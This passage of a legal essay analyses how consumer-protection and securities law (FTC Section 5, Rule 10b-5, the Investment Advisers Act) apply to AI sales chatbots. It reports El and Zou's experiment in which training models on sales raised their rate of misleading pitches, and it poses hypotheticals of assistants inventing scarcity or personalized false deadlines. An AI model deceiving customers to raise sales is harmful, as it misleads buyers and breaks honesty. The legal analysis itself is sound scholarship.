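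The franchisees then pressured the shops. According to findings the FTC adopted in its decision, one franchisee had learned in training to go through the contract so fast that shop owners had no time to ask questions. This tactic creates pressure without any claim about deadlines or supply. The final order required the companies to give future buyers seven days to cancel for a full refund. A cooling-off period restores some of the time that the pitch took away, whether or not the pressure involved a lie.

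These decisions have limits as authority for AI cases. The complaint in *Universal Credit* listed 23 numbered misrepresentations, only two of which concerned scarcity or the need to act immediately. The urgency item in the Notice applies only to money-making opportunities, so it would cover a chatbot selling trading courses but not one selling boots. Mondaq's *FTC Issues Third Round of Notices of Penalty Offenses*, a legal commentary, questioned whether courts would accept the agency's reliance on such old decisions against companies that were not involved in them.

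The FTC has been cautious about seeking penalties for false urgency. WealthPress received the Notice before the agency sued, and the complaint describes urgency claims in detail, yet the FTC based its demand for penalties under the Notice on earnings claims alone. The rule against false urgency is well established as a reading of Section 5, but the agency did not test in the newest of these cases whether breaking that rule can lead to penalties under the Notice.

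### How common it is, and whether it works

The best-known count comes from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a program that visited about 11,000 shopping websites and collected text from roughly 53,000 product pages, along with shopping carts and checkouts, then sorted the results by hand. About 11% of the sites had at least one dark pattern. Low-stock messages (632) and countdown timers (393) were among the most common types.

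Mathur and colleagues also checked whether the pressure was genuine. They counted a countdown timer as deceptive if the clock reset or the offer was still available after time ran out, and 157 of the 393 timers (40%) met that test. They confirmed deception in only 17 of the low-stock messages, under 3%. In those cases, the site's code generated the stock numbers at random or reduced them on a schedule.

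An outsider can check a countdown by waiting for it to end but can't check a shop's inventory, so the difference doesn't show that shops are more honest about stock than about time. The 17 are only the cases in which the shop's code revealed the deception, and the true number could be much higher. The study is also seven years old and predates sales chatbots, which make their claims in conversation and may leave nothing on the page for such a program to collect.

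The evidence that these tactics work is weaker than their popularity suggests. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran two large experiments in which American adults decided whether to accept a dubious data protection plan. In the first, 11.3% accepted when the screen simply offered the plan, compared with 25.8% when it used a mild set of dark patterns and 41.9% when it used an aggressive set.

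Each set combined several techniques, so the second experiment, with nearly 4,000 participants, tested techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal tedious were particularly effective. Telling people they must act now did not make them more likely to accept.

This null result deserves some weight, because much of the concern about countdown timers assumes that they work. But the result may not carry over to shopping, because participants hadn't gone looking for a data protection plan, and a deadline probably has the most effect on people who already want something and are deciding when to buy. A message can also have no effect on average but still influence a small group. And a seller that runs A/B tests would use the urgency messages that worked for it.

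A seller could cite the study to argue that its false deadline wasn't material, but its own A/B tests would be better evidence. If those tests showed that the deadline had no effect, the seller would have a stronger argument but would have to explain why it kept using the deadline.

### Three AI cases

Suppose a shop's AI assistant, which has no access to stock data, tells a customer that only two pairs of hiking boots are left in her size. The shop may have told the assistant to encourage quick decisions, or the model may have produced the phrase because it is common in sales copy. Either way, the shop has made an express claim without evidence. The FTC could challenge the claim for lack of substantiation even if exactly two pairs were left, although it probably wouldn't sue in that case.

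This is the easiest of the AI cases, and existing law already covers it. The assistant is doing much the same thing as the shops whose code picked stock numbers at random. The shop can fix the problem at little cost by connecting the assistant to its inventory and blocking any statement about stock that doesn't come from there.

An assistant with live stock data can still mislead customers. If two pairs are in the warehouse and 400 more arrive on Thursday, "only two left" is true but implies that a customer who waits until Friday will miss out. The stock figure can also become outdated during a long conversation. A careful shop would have the assistant check the figure again before repeating it and mention any expected delivery.

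A deadline that a system generates separately for each customer raises a harder question. A software company's assistant might tell a hesitant visitor, "I can hold this 20% discount for you until 6 p.m." Another visitor might get until midnight, and a third, who seems ready to pay full price, might get no discount. If the first visitor comes back the next morning and gets the same 20%, the deadline was false, and it's unlawful for the same reason as WealthPress's limit of 199 places.

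Proving this takes a different kind of evidence. In *Universal Credit*, investigators could point to one letter that went to everybody, but an AI system may write thousands of different deadlines, each for one person. An investigator can use several test accounts, let the deadlines pass and see what the assistant offers next, much as Mathur and colleagues waited for timers to expire. The company's records would be better evidence. If they showed that 10,000 customers let a "final" discount lapse and 8,700 of them received an equal or better offer within a week, investigators would not need to interpret the wording of each message.

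Now suppose the system enforces every deadline, so a visitor who returns in the morning pays full price. The limit is manufactured, but the statement is true. The FTC might argue that "I can hold this" implies an outside constraint, such as a sale that ends for everyone at six, but it would probably need survey evidence that customers understood it that way. The FTC could not make even that argument if the assistant said plainly that the discount is a personal offer that expires at six.

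Personalization also weakens the natural check on manufactured limits. In the investing course example, an honest deadline lost the publisher 80 later orders. A system that can predict who will come back can give firm deadlines only to people who are unlikely to return. The publisher then keeps most of the 80 orders and gains many of the 50 without saying anything false. A ban on false limits is therefore less effective against a well-targeted system than against a sales page that treats everyone alike.

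In the last case, the deadline is real and applies to everyone. A furniture shop's sale ends on Sunday at midnight, and the shop's assistant says so at the start of the conversation. When the customer writes that he'd like to measure the room first, the assistant mentions the deadline again. When he says he should ask his wife, it mentions the deadline a third time.

Human sellers do this too. Dennis encouraged hesitant buyers to call Raging Bull's telephone sales team, whose job was to dispel their doubts. A chatbot can do this in every conversation at almost no cost, and a company can train it to recognize what customers usually say before they leave. Companion apps that discourage users from leaving use similar timing.

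The deception test and the European blacklist entry hardly apply to repeated reminders of a real deadline. The customer may even welcome the first one, and repeating a true statement doesn't make it false. The better legal argument is that the pressure is unfair. A regulator would then have to show substantial injury that the customer couldn't reasonably avoid, and three reminders about a sofa would rarely meet that standard.

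The answer changes if the assistant leaves out a fact that makes the deadline less important. If the shop holds the same sale every month, "this ends on Sunday" is accurate, but it suggests that a customer who waits will have to pay much more, when they could get the sale price again in about four weeks. The omission is clearest when the customer asks whether there will be another sale and the assistant replies only that this one is nearly over.

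## What the seller must know or intend

A shop that misleads a customer about its next sale can break Section 5 even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone. Securities fraud is harder to prove because Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, requires scienter, meaning intent to deceive or at least recklessness. A seller who believes a false claim about a share and carelessly repeats it therefore doesn't break the rule, although the FTC could still sue over the claim.

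This difference matters for AI because a model can produce a false claim that nobody wrote, read or wanted. Courts have defined scienter mostly in cases about people, and one of the most useful of those cases involves a newsletter.

### The $1,000 tip

In May 2002, Pirate Investor, a newsletter publisher that Agora owned, emailed its subscribers an offer to double their money on May 22 by paying $1,000 for the name of a company whose shares, it said, were about to jump. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the offer in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Pirate Investor LLC* (2009). The company was USEC, a uranium enricher waiting for the American and Russian governments to approve a new pricing agreement. The email's author, writing as "Jay McDaniel", claimed that a senior executive at USEC had told him the exact day the approval would be announced.

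McDaniel was a pen name for Frank Porter Stansberry, Pirate's editor-in-chief. The SEC's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed later in the case, quotes McDaniel's guarantee that everything in the email about the company was accurate. McDaniel added that Porter Stansberry had agreed to vouch for him.

Stansberry had spoken to a USEC executive, Steven Wingfield, for about an hour, while a colleague of Wingfield's took notes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's trial decision, *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Agora, Inc* (2007), includes Wingfield's account of the call. He said he expected approval in the near term but gave no date. He also said he hoped for good news from a presidential summit later that month, and suggested that Stansberry check back after it.

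Pirate sent the email first to about 20,000 addresses and eventually to more than 800,000. It sold 1,217 reports and kept about $1 million after refunds. Stansberry received $200,400 of that. No announcement came on May 22, and USEC's shares fell that day from $9.54 to $8.20. The governments' approval became public on June 19. One buyer borrowed on a credit card to help pay for 7,500 shares and lost about $7,200.

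The SEC sued in 2003. It had to prove that the defendants:

1. made a false statement or a misleading omission
2. did so on a point that was material to investors
3. acted with scienter
4. did all this "in connection with" somebody's trade in securities.

The lie was about the source of the tip. "An executive told me" is a claim about a past event, so it is easier to call false when it is made than a forecast is. The lie was also material, because an investor would treat a tip differently if it came from inside the company, and buyers testified that the source had mattered to them. Trading in USEC peaked at about nine times the average of the previous 30 days on May 21, the day the email told people to buy.

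The courts inferred scienter from the phone call because Stansberry had taken part in it and knew what Wingfield had and hadn't said. The defendants objected that this confused proof that a statement was false with proof that the speaker was at fault. The Fourth Circuit answered that the finding depended on the fact that Stansberry had been in a position to know the truth. He also had a motive, since few people would pay $1,000 for a stock tip that had no inside source.

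The trial judge gave two reasons for finding that Pirate had scienter too. First, Stansberry ran the company and was acting for it, so the judge attributed his state of mind to Pirate. Second, the judge found that Pirate itself had been reckless. Recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading people, one the speaker knows about or that is too obvious to miss. An editor at Pirate normally checked each publication, but Stansberry edited this one himself, so nobody else checked it. The judge concluded that letting one man write, edit and publish such extravagant claims showed a reckless disregard for the truth.

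This finding was only a fallback, and a trial decision doesn't bind other courts. But nothing else in the case comes as close to describing a company whose AI system writes and sends its own sales copy.

### A report about shares or a sale of shares?

The defendants had a better argument on the fourth element. They had sold a report, not shares, and hadn't traded in USEC themselves. They would have received their $1,000 even if no reader had bought a share. On this view, the scheme was ordinary fraud, outside the SEC's authority.

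The Fourth Circuit considered four factors, none of them essential. It found that the scheme depended on securities trades, because early buyers had pushed up the share price and later versions of the email used the rise from $7 to $9 to sell more reports. The relationship between a publisher and its readers doesn't necessarily involve trading, which favored the defendants. But the report repeated the lie after people had paid and told them to call their brokers, which clearly showed that the defendants intended readers to trade.

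The last factor was whether a reasonable investor would rely on this kind of message. The court doubted that any would rely on a mass email boasting of inside information, but it still counted the factor against the defendants because they had sent the email to subscribers of online investment newsletters, who they knew relied on such advice.

The same reasoning would probably cover a chatbot that sells tips on named shares to customers who have followed its tips before. A chatbot that sells a general trading course is less closely connected to any particular trade, so the FTC would be the more natural agency to bring a case.

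### The speech defense

Stansberry and Pirate also claimed the protection the Supreme Court gave the press in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Under that decision, public officials can win a libel case only with clear and convincing proof of "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Several news organizations supported the defendants because they feared that publishers of financial news would otherwise face fraud suits over ordinary commentary.

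The Fourth Circuit rejected the defense because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. It also refused to create an exception for "disinterested publishers", because section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the statute behind the rule, applies to any person. The trial judge had relied more on the nature of the email, which he classed as commercial speech because its only purpose was to propose a sale. He added that the SEC had proved its case by clear and convincing evidence anyway.

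Recklessness satisfies both actual malice and scienter, so the dispute was largely about how strong the proof had to be. The court could dismiss the speech argument quickly because section 10(b) forbids actual fraud and the SEC had proved the necessary state of mind. *Pirate Investor* would therefore give much less support to a rule that punished honest mistakes about shares.

The courts ordered Stansberry and Pirate to give up the $1,002,000, plus $310,620 in interest, and to pay penalties of $120,000 each. They also banned both from committing further securities fraud. Agora, the parent company, was not liable because the SEC hadn't shown that it made the false statements.

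Suppose Pirate had instead given notes of the phone call to a language model, which drafted the email and made up the line about May 22. If Stansberry had read the draft, he would have known the line was false, and the case would have been the same. If he had sent it unread, he would have known what Wingfield said but not what the email said. The SEC would have needed to show that sending it unread was reckless. It would probably have succeeded with one email full of startling claims, but recklessness would have been harder to show if the model had written a million different emails, nearly all accurate.

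### What test records prove

The A/B tests that show a claim matters to buyers can also help show what the seller knew. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022) concerns a company that offered free credit monitoring and advertised credit cards to its members. From 2018 to 2021, it told many of them that they were "pre-approved" for a card, although the card companies hadn't approved them. For many of these offers, the card companies turned down almost a third of applicants. Applying also put an inquiry on their credit reports, which in many cases lowered their scores.

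In Credit Karma's A/B tests, more people clicked on "pre-approved" than on a claim that they had "excellent" odds of approval. (The size of the increase is redacted in the public version of the complaint.) An internal document attributed the increase to the certainty that the phrase gave people. The FTC alleged that the company knew this certainty was false and used the phrase deliberately.

The test alone shows that the phrase affected people's choices, not that Credit Karma knew it was misleading, because "pre-approved" might have won just as easily if it had been true. The evidence of knowledge came mainly from other records. Credit Karma's training materials prepared customer service staff for members who asked how they could have been declined for a pre-approved card. One support agent conceded to a frustrated customer that if members only have a good chance, "then we should call it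 that". Someone who had seen both the test results and the complaints would have known that the phrase worked because people believed it, and that many of them were wrong.

The FTC did not need to show that Credit Karma knew its claims were deceptive to establish a violation. In its single count, it alleged only that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, issued in January 2023, also requires the company to keep records of any A/B tests, surveys and similar research on its approval claims, which would make it much easier to prove knowledge in a future case.

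Similar records could decide a case under Rule 10b-5. A publisher that knows a claim about a share is false, and keeps using it because it sells, is committing fraud. In an ordinary A/B test, somebody has to write both versions and choose one, but when a company trains a model on sales, perhaps nobody sees two versions side by side. The records will show average sales or clicks, but will show how often the model misleads people only if the company measured that too.

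### How much more often would it mislead people?

El and Zou measured it in simulated markets using two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions, with instructions to stay true to the description.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the 20 buyers, who were characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The buyers read two pitches for a product, commented on them and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the sales models only on the pitch that most buyers preferred. In the text feedback method, they also trained the models to predict the buyers' comments, so that the models could learn why a pitch had won.

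El and Zou looked for misrepresentation by asking a stronger model, GPT-4o, about each pitch for 1,024 products that hadn't appeared in training. They took the question's language from Section 5 on unfair and deceptive practices but worded it oddly, asking whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimized such practices rather than whether the pitch itself was deceptive. Still, GPT-4o's answers matched human judgments on 18 of the 20 pitches that El and Zou checked.

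| Model and training method | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change | Extra flagged pitches per million | Share of choices won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% | 5,200 | 50.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | 3,600 | 50.5% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% | 1,300 | 56.3% |
| Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | 3,200 | 55.9% |

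An increase of 57% sounds much more serious than a rise from 0.91% to 1.43%, although both describe the same change. At those rates, a company that sends a million pitches would send about 5,200 more misleading ones.

That result is also weak evidence. The increase is about five pitches out of 1,024, and if training had changed nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The overall pattern is better evidence, because the rate rose in all four comparisons and again in all four when El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles.

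The table gives less support to the idea that the models learned to mislead because misleading pitches sell. Qwen had the largest increases in flagged pitches but sold hardly any better, while Llama had smaller increases and sold clearly better. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama's rejection fine-tuning and the rise from its text feedback training.

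El and Zou also showed real people pairs of descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the result with simulated buyers. This suggests that the simulation was a fair guide to first impressions. But participants didn't spend any money, and the test didn't measure whether the pitches they preferred were the misleading ones.

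Simulated buyers also never receive the product. Real customers return a watch case that isn't made of the advertised material, and they leave bad reviews, so a company that subtracts refunds from sales might see less of this effect. Larger models may also follow the instruction to stay truthful more reliably than these two did. Tannenbaum's sales agent, which its company had trained to avoid unsupported claims, shows that sales can rise without more falsehoods. The study makes it plausible that training on sales alone can raise the rate of misleading claims, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much a current commercial system would mislead people.

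### The gap, premise by premise

The problem for Rule 10b-5 can be set out as an argument:

1. A company trains a model to raise sales, which is lawful.
2. Some false claims sell better than the true ones the model might otherwise make.
3. Training therefore makes such claims more likely, even though nobody asked for them.
4. No person writes, reads or approves the particular false claim that a customer sees.
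5. Scienter requires somebody to know that the claim is false, or to be reckless about it.
6. The model has no state of mind that counts.

It seems to follow that nobody committed fraud, although the same sentence would have been fraud if a salesperson had knowingly written it.

The second and third premises are empirical, and El and Zou's results give them only moderate support, but they don't need to hold for every product for the gap to exist in some cases. The fourth premise is true of many chatbots, but a company that never saw a particular sentence may still know that its system produces sentences of that kind. Most of the proposed answers therefore dispute the fifth premise or would change the rule behind it.

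Section 5 has no such gap, and not all securities laws require scienter. Parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities, require only negligence. The gap matters most when the SEC has to rely on Rule 10b-5, as it did against Pirate.

### Recklessness once the rate is known

Suppose a publisher's chatbot sells stock reports and makes a million pitches a year. An audit of 2,000 pitches finds that 28 (1.4%) invent a source or a past result, which implies about 14,000 such pitches a year. The publisher's engineers propose a filter that would catch 90% of them. Management rejects it because it would reduce sales by 2%.

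This looks like recklessness, because the publisher knows about the danger, could remove most of it cheaply, and leaves it in place to make money. The publisher can't tell in advance which customers will receive the 14,000, but that would be a strange reason to excuse it.

Knowing its error rate isn't enough by itself to make the publisher reckless. It could reply that 98.6% of its pitches are fine, so it has good reason to believe any given one. Newspapers also know that some of their articles will contain errors, and nobody calls them reckless for continuing to publish. But the comparison works only if the publisher takes similar care, such as checking the claims that matter most and correcting mistakes. Courts would have to consider how high the error rate is, how much harm the errors do and what it would cost to prevent them.

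The trial decision in the Pirate case also describes scienter as the lack of a genuine belief that the information is accurate. Taken literally, this would cover every unreviewed chatbot reply, since the company has no belief about a sentence it has never seen. That reading is too broad, because it would treat a company with excellent safeguards the same as one with none.

A greater weakness of the recklessness standard is that it can reward ignorance, because a publisher that never audits its chatbot has no damaging report in its files. The law partly deals with this by treating it as reckless to ignore a danger that is too obvious to miss, and the trial judge was willing to find recklessness where a company had dropped its usual check. But Pirate's conduct could be compared with its normal editing procedure, and the claims in its email were extraordinary. The danger that a chatbot will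 invent a modest claim in one pitch out of 70 is less obvious.

### Negligence

Under a negligence standard, a regulator would ask whether the company took reasonable care. A company that trains a chatbot on sales, gives it claims to make about shares and never checks whether they are accurate has probably been negligent, even if it doesn't know how often they are wrong. The standard therefore gives companies a reason to audit the claims.

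*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article about AI agents that cause personal injury, argues that excusing developers because they couldn't foresee the specific way their system went wrong would put responsibility in the wrong place. The argument seems even stronger for sales. A developer can easily foresee that a system rewarded only for orders may start to exaggerate, even though nobody can predict which false claim it will invent.

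A negligence standard has drawbacks too. Nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a sales chatbot, so companies would face some years of uncertainty. The same rule would also cover both honest carelessness and deliberate inventions such as Stansberry's insider. Lower penalties for negligence could preserve that distinction.

### Agents without intentions

The law professors Ayres and Balkin offer a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They regard AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions of their own. If liability depends on intention, an owner could escape it by using such an agent. They suggest two remedies, both with precedents in existing law.

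The law could apply mental-state requirements to an AI program in two ways. It could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could replace the mental state with a standard of conduct. Under the second approach, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program would have to act reasonably where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being. In the proposal for defamation, this includes choosing training data carefully, filtering outputs, testing for problems and updating the system, and a warning to users wouldn't excuse a poor design.

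These remedies can lead to different results. Suppose the publisher in the example installs the filter, and 1,400 false pitches a year still get through. These are foreseeable, so the presumption would treat the program as intending them, and a court might find fraud. Under the conduct standard, the publisher has probably done enough. Ayres and Balkin don't apply their proposal to securities fraud in detail, but the conduct standard seems better suited to it. The word "fraud" would lose most of its meaning if it covered errors that a company took sensible steps to prevent.

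They defend the change by arguing that the best reasons for requiring a guilty mind are that people have liberty worth protecting and that fear of liability can deter them from saying valuable things. Programs have no such liberty and don't censor themselves out of fear.

One objection is that liability for negligent errors could deter companies from speaking through software. A publisher might withdraw a chatbot that gives useful commentary on shares, and its readers would lose something. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' interests normally justify no more protection for speech than speakers' interests do. But the publisher still has its own interest in speaking through the software, and the Fourth Circuit's quick dismissal of the speech defense in *Pirate Investor* concerned intentional fraud rather than negligence. The objection is fairly weak for plain sales pitches, since the law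 gives commercial speech less protection and misleading commercial speech very little, but it is more serious for general market commentary.

Their proposal would also require at least recklessness for a false claim in a letter that a person wrote, but only negligence for the same claim from a chatbot. Many sales letters now fall between these cases because a model writes the draft and a person edits it. Ayres and Balkin apply the ordinary rules, with some additional duties of care, to people who publish defamatory AI output, and a similar approach could work for sales letters. It is fair to hold someone who reads and approves a draft responsible for what they knew at the time.

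Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, dispute the sixth premise instead. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Their factors could suit a sales agent that tries one false claim after another until the customer gives in. They fit El and Zou's models less well, because each model wrote a single paragraph, slightly less accurately after training.

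Congress could also settle the matter by statute. Ayres and Balkin point to a bill that Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in December 2023. It would have removed the scienter requirement and made people strictly liable for securities violations unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. In August 2026, the senators introduced another bill with the same title, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

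A reasonable-steps defense would put much of the burden on the party that has the training records and can afford the audit. But some people would still lose money to false claims that got past a good filter, and the defense would protect the company from securities fraud liability. The FTC could still act on those claims, because reasonable care is no defense to deception under Section 5.

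## Publisher or adviser: when personal advice brings a duty of loyalty

Fraud law mostly concerns what a seller says. A newsletter's owner can describe a share accurately and recommend it without disclosing a plan to sell it next week. Whether readers are entitled to know about that plan depends largely on whether the law treats the publisher as an investment adviser. An adviser owes clients loyalty, while a publisher generally owes readers only honesty. AI makes this distinction harder to apply because a publisher can now give every subscriber, at almost no cost, something that looks like personal advice.

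### Who counts as an adviser

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is anyone who, for compensation, makes a business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. Written advice and regular reports about securities both count. This definition would cover nearly every financial newsletter, but the Act excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

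Christopher Lowe ran an advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration. His convictions included misappropriating a client's money and stealing from a bank. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks, and the largest newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him, arguing that he was acting as an unregistered adviser, but it lost.

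The Court read the exclusion as protecting publications that are genuine, regular and impersonal. A genuine publication contains disinterested commentary, unlike the material of a "tout", who promotes shares for his own gain. This test applies to the publication, not its owner's character, so Lowe's convictions didn't count against him. The Court interpreted regularity loosely. Lowe had advertised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months, but the Court cared about whether he timed them to market events, and nothing suggested that he did.

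The requirement that advice be impersonal comes more from the Act's history than from the exclusion's wording. An investment counselor told Congress in 1940 that the profession's work was "tailor-made" and depended on close contact with each client. The Court concluded that Congress wanted to regulate that kind of relationship without licensing the press. In a footnote, it noted that the SEC had not shown control over subscribers' money, authority to make decisions for their accounts, or individual exchanges with them about investments.

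Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he didn't contest the ban on personal advice by hotline in the Supreme Court. He therefore still couldn't discuss a stock with a subscriber by telephone, even though he could print his opinion of it for 19,000 people.

Three justices agreed that Lowe should win but thought the majority had misread the Act. They thought he was an adviser, but that the First Amendment prevented the SEC from stopping his newsletters altogether.

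### What the duty adds

The most important consequence of adviser status is a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put another person's interests ahead of one's own. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963) shows what this duty means for a newsletter. Capital Gains mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them shortly afterwards as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose within days. It did not tell subscribers about this practice, which is known as scalping.

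Capital Gains was a registered adviser, so the exclusion wasn't at issue. It argued that it honestly believed in its advice, and the lower courts sided with it because the SEC hadn't proved an intent to injure clients or an actual loss. The Supreme Court held that the SEC didn't have to prove either. Congress wanted to eliminate or expose any interest that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that wasn't disinterested. A firm that profits from a quick rise may, without noticing, favor shares that will jump this week over shares that will do well for ten years. Clients can't judge that risk unless they know about the firm's trades. The SEC was asking only for an order requiring the firm to disclose them.

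The words "or unconsciously" make this duty useful for AI. Scienter is hard to prove when a model wrote the statement, but under *Capital Gains* a court can instead ask whether the adviser had an interest in the advice and told the client. A company that rewards its model for selling a premium service knows it has such an interest, even if nobody can say how much the reward influenced a particular answer.

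Publishers outside the Act still can't lie. Pirate Investor was liable for fraud without any finding that it owed its readers a fiduciary duty. As the SEC argued in that case, the duty mattered in earlier decisions because the defendants had committed fraud by staying silent.

It is less clear whether a scalping newsletter could now stay outside the Act. The U.S. Supreme Court considered Lowe's publications genuine partly because nobody suggested that he was promoting shares he owned, so a publisher that hid such a conflict might lose the exclusion. But the Court also mentioned a columnist in a plainly excluded publication as a possible scalper, and pointed to other fraud laws as remedies. That implies that scalping doesn't always end the exclusion.

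### Chat rooms and automatic trading

Yun Soo Oh Park, who called himself Tokyo Joe, sold stock picks online in the late 1990s. Between July 1998 and May 1999, his membership grew from about 200 to 3,800. Members received his picks by email and could question him in a chat room. By mid-1999, new members paid $100 a month for the basic service and another $100 for the chat.

The SEC accused him of scalping. According to its complaint, he bought 16,000 shares of Vialink on December 11, 1998. On December 14 he placed an order to sell them and, one minute later, told members to buy. Vialink closed that day at $8.50, up from $7.38 on the day he bought, and he sold all his shares at a profit.

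In *SEC v. Park* (2000), Park argued that he was only a publisher because he never tailored his picks to anyone's needs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss the case. If the allegations were true, Park's commentary wasn't disinterested and he had timed it to exploit the market. He had also answered members' questions individually. Park said those conversations were about his own picks, not the members' portfolios, but the judge observed that members had often adopted his picks.

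The chat room is a better ground for the ruling than some of the judge's other reasons. He gave weight to Park's sending emails to individual accounts, but nearly all newsletters now arrive that way, and sending advice to an individual address doesn't make it personal. He also left open whether advice aimed at the kind of person who joins a stock-picking site might count as tailored, a reading that would threaten any specialist magazine.

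Park settled without admitting the allegations. According to the SEC's *Yun Soo Oh Park and Tokyo Joe's Societe Anonyme Corp* (2001), he and his company paid $754,630, including their profits of $279,696 from 13 instances of scalping and one paid promotion. The ruling has still had some influence. An official comment from the Maine Legislature on state securities law cites it for the point that internet publishers, like print publishers, are exempt only if their publications are genuine and of general and regular circulation.

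A publisher can also lose the exclusion by gaining control over subscribers' money. In auto-trading, a subscriber authorizes a broker to take instructions directly from a newsletter. The SEC warned investors in 2009 that the broker then trades without asking the subscriber what to buy, when or at what price. The trades may be the same for every subscriber, with no tailoring, but subscribers no longer decide whether to follow the advice.

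In 2006 the SEC settled with Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher involved in auto-trading. The SEC found that the company had acted as an unregistered adviser and broken the Act's fraud and advertising rules. The SEC's *Proposed Distribution Plan* records that the company had to pay $1,641,141 in profits and interest and a $350,000 penalty. Martin Weiss, its founder, and a colleague paid penalties of $100,000 and $75,000, and gave up $1 each in profits. A notice from the SEC (2006) describes another auto-trading settlement, with Terry's Tips.

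Weiss Research's *Terms and Conditions* describe the company as "strictly" a publisher that doesn't give individual advice. Such a notice can remind staff not to give individual advice, but it won't protect a publisher that gives it anyway.

### Three AI services

The easiest AI case is a weekly report that a model writes and a publisher sends unchanged to 20,000 subscribers. The exclusion describes the publication, and nothing in *Lowe* suggests that a person has to write it. The publisher could still lose the exclusion if the companies in the report paid for favorable coverage. It would also risk losing the exclusion if it let the model send an alert whenever a share price moved sharply, because the exclusion doesn't cover bulletins timed to market events.

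Training the model on subscription renewals is harder to classify. Suppose readers renew more often after reports on volatile biotech shares than after reports on index funds, and the model learns to recommend biotech. The publisher has no financial stake in biotech shares and, like Lowe, only wants to keep its subscribers. The report would probably remain exempt, even though the model now picks recommendations for their appeal rather than their soundness, as human newsletter writers have always been free to do.

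Suppose a subscriber tells the publisher's chatbot that she is 62, plans to retire in three years and has 70% of her savings in one chip maker. She asks whether to sell, and the chatbot tells her to move half of the money into a particular bond fund. This is individual advice about her portfolio and her needs. If she pays for the service, the publisher is very probably acting as an adviser. How far the First Amendment protects one-to-one advice is a separate question. As an adviser, the publisher would have to tell her if it earned a commission on the bond fund, or if it had trained the chatbot to sell a $2,000 premium service to people close to retirement.

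The publisher could instead restrict the chatbot to quoting its newsletter. If the subscriber asks what last month's issue said about the chip maker, the chatbot works as an index. But if she asks "Should I sell mine?" and gets the same quotation, she will reasonably take it as an answer about her own shares, which makes the exchange closer to those in Park's chat room. A cautious publisher would have the chatbot decline that question.

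A general-purpose assistant could give her the same answer, but the Act covers only those in the business of giving investment advice for compensation. A company whose assistant also writes recipes and fixes computer code could argue it is in a different business. That argument is reasonable if investment questions are incidental, but much weaker if the company advertises the assistant as a money coach or collects fees from brokers for sending them customers. An assistant that can place trades without asking has the same control over accounts as an auto-trading newsletter.

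A newsletter that a model rewrites for each reader falls between the weekly report and the chatbot. If the model changes only the length, vocabulary or order of the articles, the advice stays the same and the exclusion should still apply. But if a 30-year-old reads "buy" and a 70-year-old reads "avoid" because of their ages, the publisher is giving individual advice. A practical test is whether readers with different finances get different recommendations. This test applies even if the model guesses their finances from the articles they open.

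The distinction in *Lowe* between publishers and advisers doesn't work when only the arguments differ. Suppose a newsletter tells all 20,000 readers to buy the same gold-mining share, but gives each reader the argument that their past clicks suggest will persuade them. One reads that gold protects a pension against inflation, and another that clever investors are buying early. *Lowe* treated advice as personal when it was suited to a client's portfolio or needs, and these letters are suited only to what each reader finds persuasive. The publisher might therefore keep its exclusion from the definition of an investment adviser.

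That result would be hard to reconcile with the reason for the exclusion. The Court thought that personal communications carry dangers of deception and overreaching that don't arise when a publisher sells the same publication to all buyers on the open market. Other readers and critics can examine an ordinary newsletter, but only the recipient sees each of these 20,000 letters. A court would have good grounds for treating them as personal, though it would have to extend the usual test.

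### The SEC's proposal on optimized tools

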